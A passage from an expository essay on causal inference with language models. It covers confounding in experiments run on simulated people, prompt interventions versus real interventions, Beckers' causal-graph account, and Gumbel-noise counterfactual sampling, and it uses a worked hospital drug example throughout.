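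To reduce the differences, the researchers asked each simulated person further questions under both conditions. They picked one set of answers at random and wrote it into the prompt for both. In the hospital, this would take the patient's severity from the drug condition half the time and from the other condition half the time. The share of severely ill patients would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 in both, and the recovery rates would be the correct 0.70 and 0.50. (The 0.5 matches the real hospital only because half of its patients take the drug. In general, the method makes the two groups alike without guaranteeing that they resemble the real population.)

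In the survey experiment, the distances eventually fell, although general facts such as income and education first increased them for some models, including Qwen3. Questions closely related to the topic reduced them. In the conversations about books and films, the method worked for many models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects also changed over the first few rounds and then settled. If the two groups had been alike from the start, the extra facts should have made little difference. Lin, Yun and colleagues recommend treating experiments on simulated people as observational studies unless there is evidence otherwise.

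### The tester does choose the prompt

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) starts from the opposite position, treating a comparison of two products on simulated users as a randomised experiment in which random assignment holds "by construction" because the researcher controls it. This is right for characteristics given in the prompt, such as age, because a coin flip assigns treatments without regard to them. But random assignment doesn't stop the treatment named in the prompt from affecting the characteristics that the model fills in itself.

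The philosopher Sander Beckers has worked out exactly what the tester's control over the prompt implies. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, represents a language model as a causal graph. The prompt affects the first word of the reply, the prompt and the first word affect the second, and so on. No variable in the graph affects the prompt, so an intervention on it has no arrows to remove. Intervening and observing therefore give the same probabilities:

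P(reply | do(prompt)) = P(reply | prompt)

Beckers extends this to counterfactuals. Suppose somebody asked a model for its favorite color and it replied "Blue". We can find out what it might have replied to a question about its favorite food by asking that question now, because the first reply gives no information about the second. Seeing, doing and imagining therefore give the same probabilities, as long as only the prompt changes. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because we know the causal graph and Beckers treats the model's choice of words as truly random.

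This argument justifies the experiments in which testers change a line of a prompt and measure the output. But what they measure is the effect of the text. For a model that treats the drug as evidence, that differs from the effect of the drug:

| What changes | What the tester measures | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt says that the patient got the drug instead of that she did not | Share of replies reporting a recovery | 0.58 − 0.62 = −0.04 |
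| The hospital gives the drug to everyone instead of nobody | Share of patients who recover | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 |

The −0.04 is a real causal effect of a sentence on a language model. In the hospital, severity affects who gets the drug, whereas in the simulation, the sentence about the drug affects how ill the imagined patient is, which in turn affects the reply. Lin, Yun and colleagues call this confounding because the model learned the association from confounded data. But in the simulation, severity lies on the path from the prompt to the reply, so randomising the prompt can't remove its influence.

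The effect a tester needs to measure depends on the purpose of the test. Someone checking whether a hiring model reacts to the name on a CV needs the effect of the text, including whatever the model infers from the name. A shop that wants to know how a price rise would change its sales needs the effect of the price itself.

### What an ideal intervention would need

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gives a condition for when an AI agent's action counts as an intervention. If the agent's control signal sets the value of a variable X independently of X's causes and noise, then the outcomes Y follow P(Y | do(X=x)). An agent that changes a price in a shop's database can meet this condition. Chang and Geng say the condition fails when the agent only rephrases a prompt to the same language model it is reasoning with.

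An action in the real world is not always an intervention either. Suppose an agent checks the stock before it raises a price, and low stock also limits sales. The price then depends on something that affects sales, just as a doctor's prescription depends on the patient's illness. Choosing the price at random would solve this.

An ideal intervention must also directly change only the variable it targets. Chang and Geng assume this in their proof, but the assumption can be false even if the agent chooses at random. For example, if changing the price also sends every customer an email, the sales figures will reflect both the price and the email.

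This second requirement is harder for prompts to meet. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators* (Okita, 2026) tells a model to "assume mastery" of a mathematical concept and measures how much more often it solves a problem. Okita argues that this is an intervention because a program chooses the concept without regard to the problem's difficulty. A drug trial is valid whether or not anyone knows how the drug works. The argument supports independence, but the prompt might still change more than the concept it names, and Okita acknowledges that it could activate other concepts directly.

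Okita deals with this by assuming a limit, δ, on the distance between the answers under the prompt and the answers under an ideal intervention. This is the same measure of distance that Lin, Yun and colleagues used. If the tester collects M answers, the error in the estimated effect is then at most about

δ + (sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√M)

Collecting more answers reduces the second term but leaves δ unchanged. In the hospital example, δ is 0.12, the gap between 0.58 and 0.70, but the tester has to know the correct answer to calculate it. If the tester prompts the model about both treatment and non-treatment, the two errors can add up to 0.24, which is the gap between −0.04 and +0.20. Okita lists conditions that should keep δ small, such as the model storing each concept separately, but does not measure δ.

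Okita's experiment gives only weak support for the method. On 67 problems, the most helpful concept raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model, by 0.219, compared with 0.039 for an unrelated concept. But the most helpful concept was the best of about eight per problem, and each estimate came from only ten answers. If the model normally solved a problem 30% of the time, the best of eight useless concepts would appear to raise that by about 0.2 by chance. Testing the most helpful concepts again on fresh answers would show how much of the effect was real.

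### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Counterfactuals about a single reply raise one more question, which is whether the model's random choices should stay the same when the prompt changes. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, show how to keep them the same. A language model gives every possible next word a score. Their method adds a separate random number to each score, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and picks the word with the highest total:

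next word = the w with the highest score(w) + U(w)

This produces each word as often as ordinary sampling does, but puts all the randomness into the U's. Given a text the model has already written, a program can draw values of U that would have produced it, then change the model and generate the text again with those values.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study edits to two older models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. Edits aimed at one feature, such as gender, also changed unrelated parts of the text. Directly changing a model's activations or weights therefore doesn't guarantee that everything else stays the same. Pona and colleagues note that this kind of causal model can also represent changes to the prompt.

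Fixing the noise can change the answer considerably. Suppose a model answers "yes" 50% of the time to one prompt and 70% of the time to another, and in one run it answered "no" to the first. If we keep the same Gumbel noise, the probability that it would have answered "yes" to the second is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. If we follow Beckers and simply run the second prompt, the probability is 0.7.

This is the same choice as the one between the hospital model with shared noise and the one with unrelated noise, and no number of runs can settle it. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other noise models are possible, and defend theirs partly on the grounds that researchers have long used it to study human decisions. Beckers objects that it favors replies close to the original, which is useful for some purposes but not for others, such as finding small changes to a prompt that greatly change the reply.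 He also doesn't think the answer should depend on the random numbers a computer actually uses. If those came from the clock, what the model would have replied on Tuesday could depend on the exact time.

Most batteries can avoid this choice because they compare rates over many runs, and both methods give the same rates, 50% and 70%. Reusing the same random numbers also doesn't guarantee the same imagined patient. A sentence about the drug changes the scores to which the program adds those numbers, so the patient can come out more severely ill. To hold her illness constant, the tester has to state in the prompt how ill she is.
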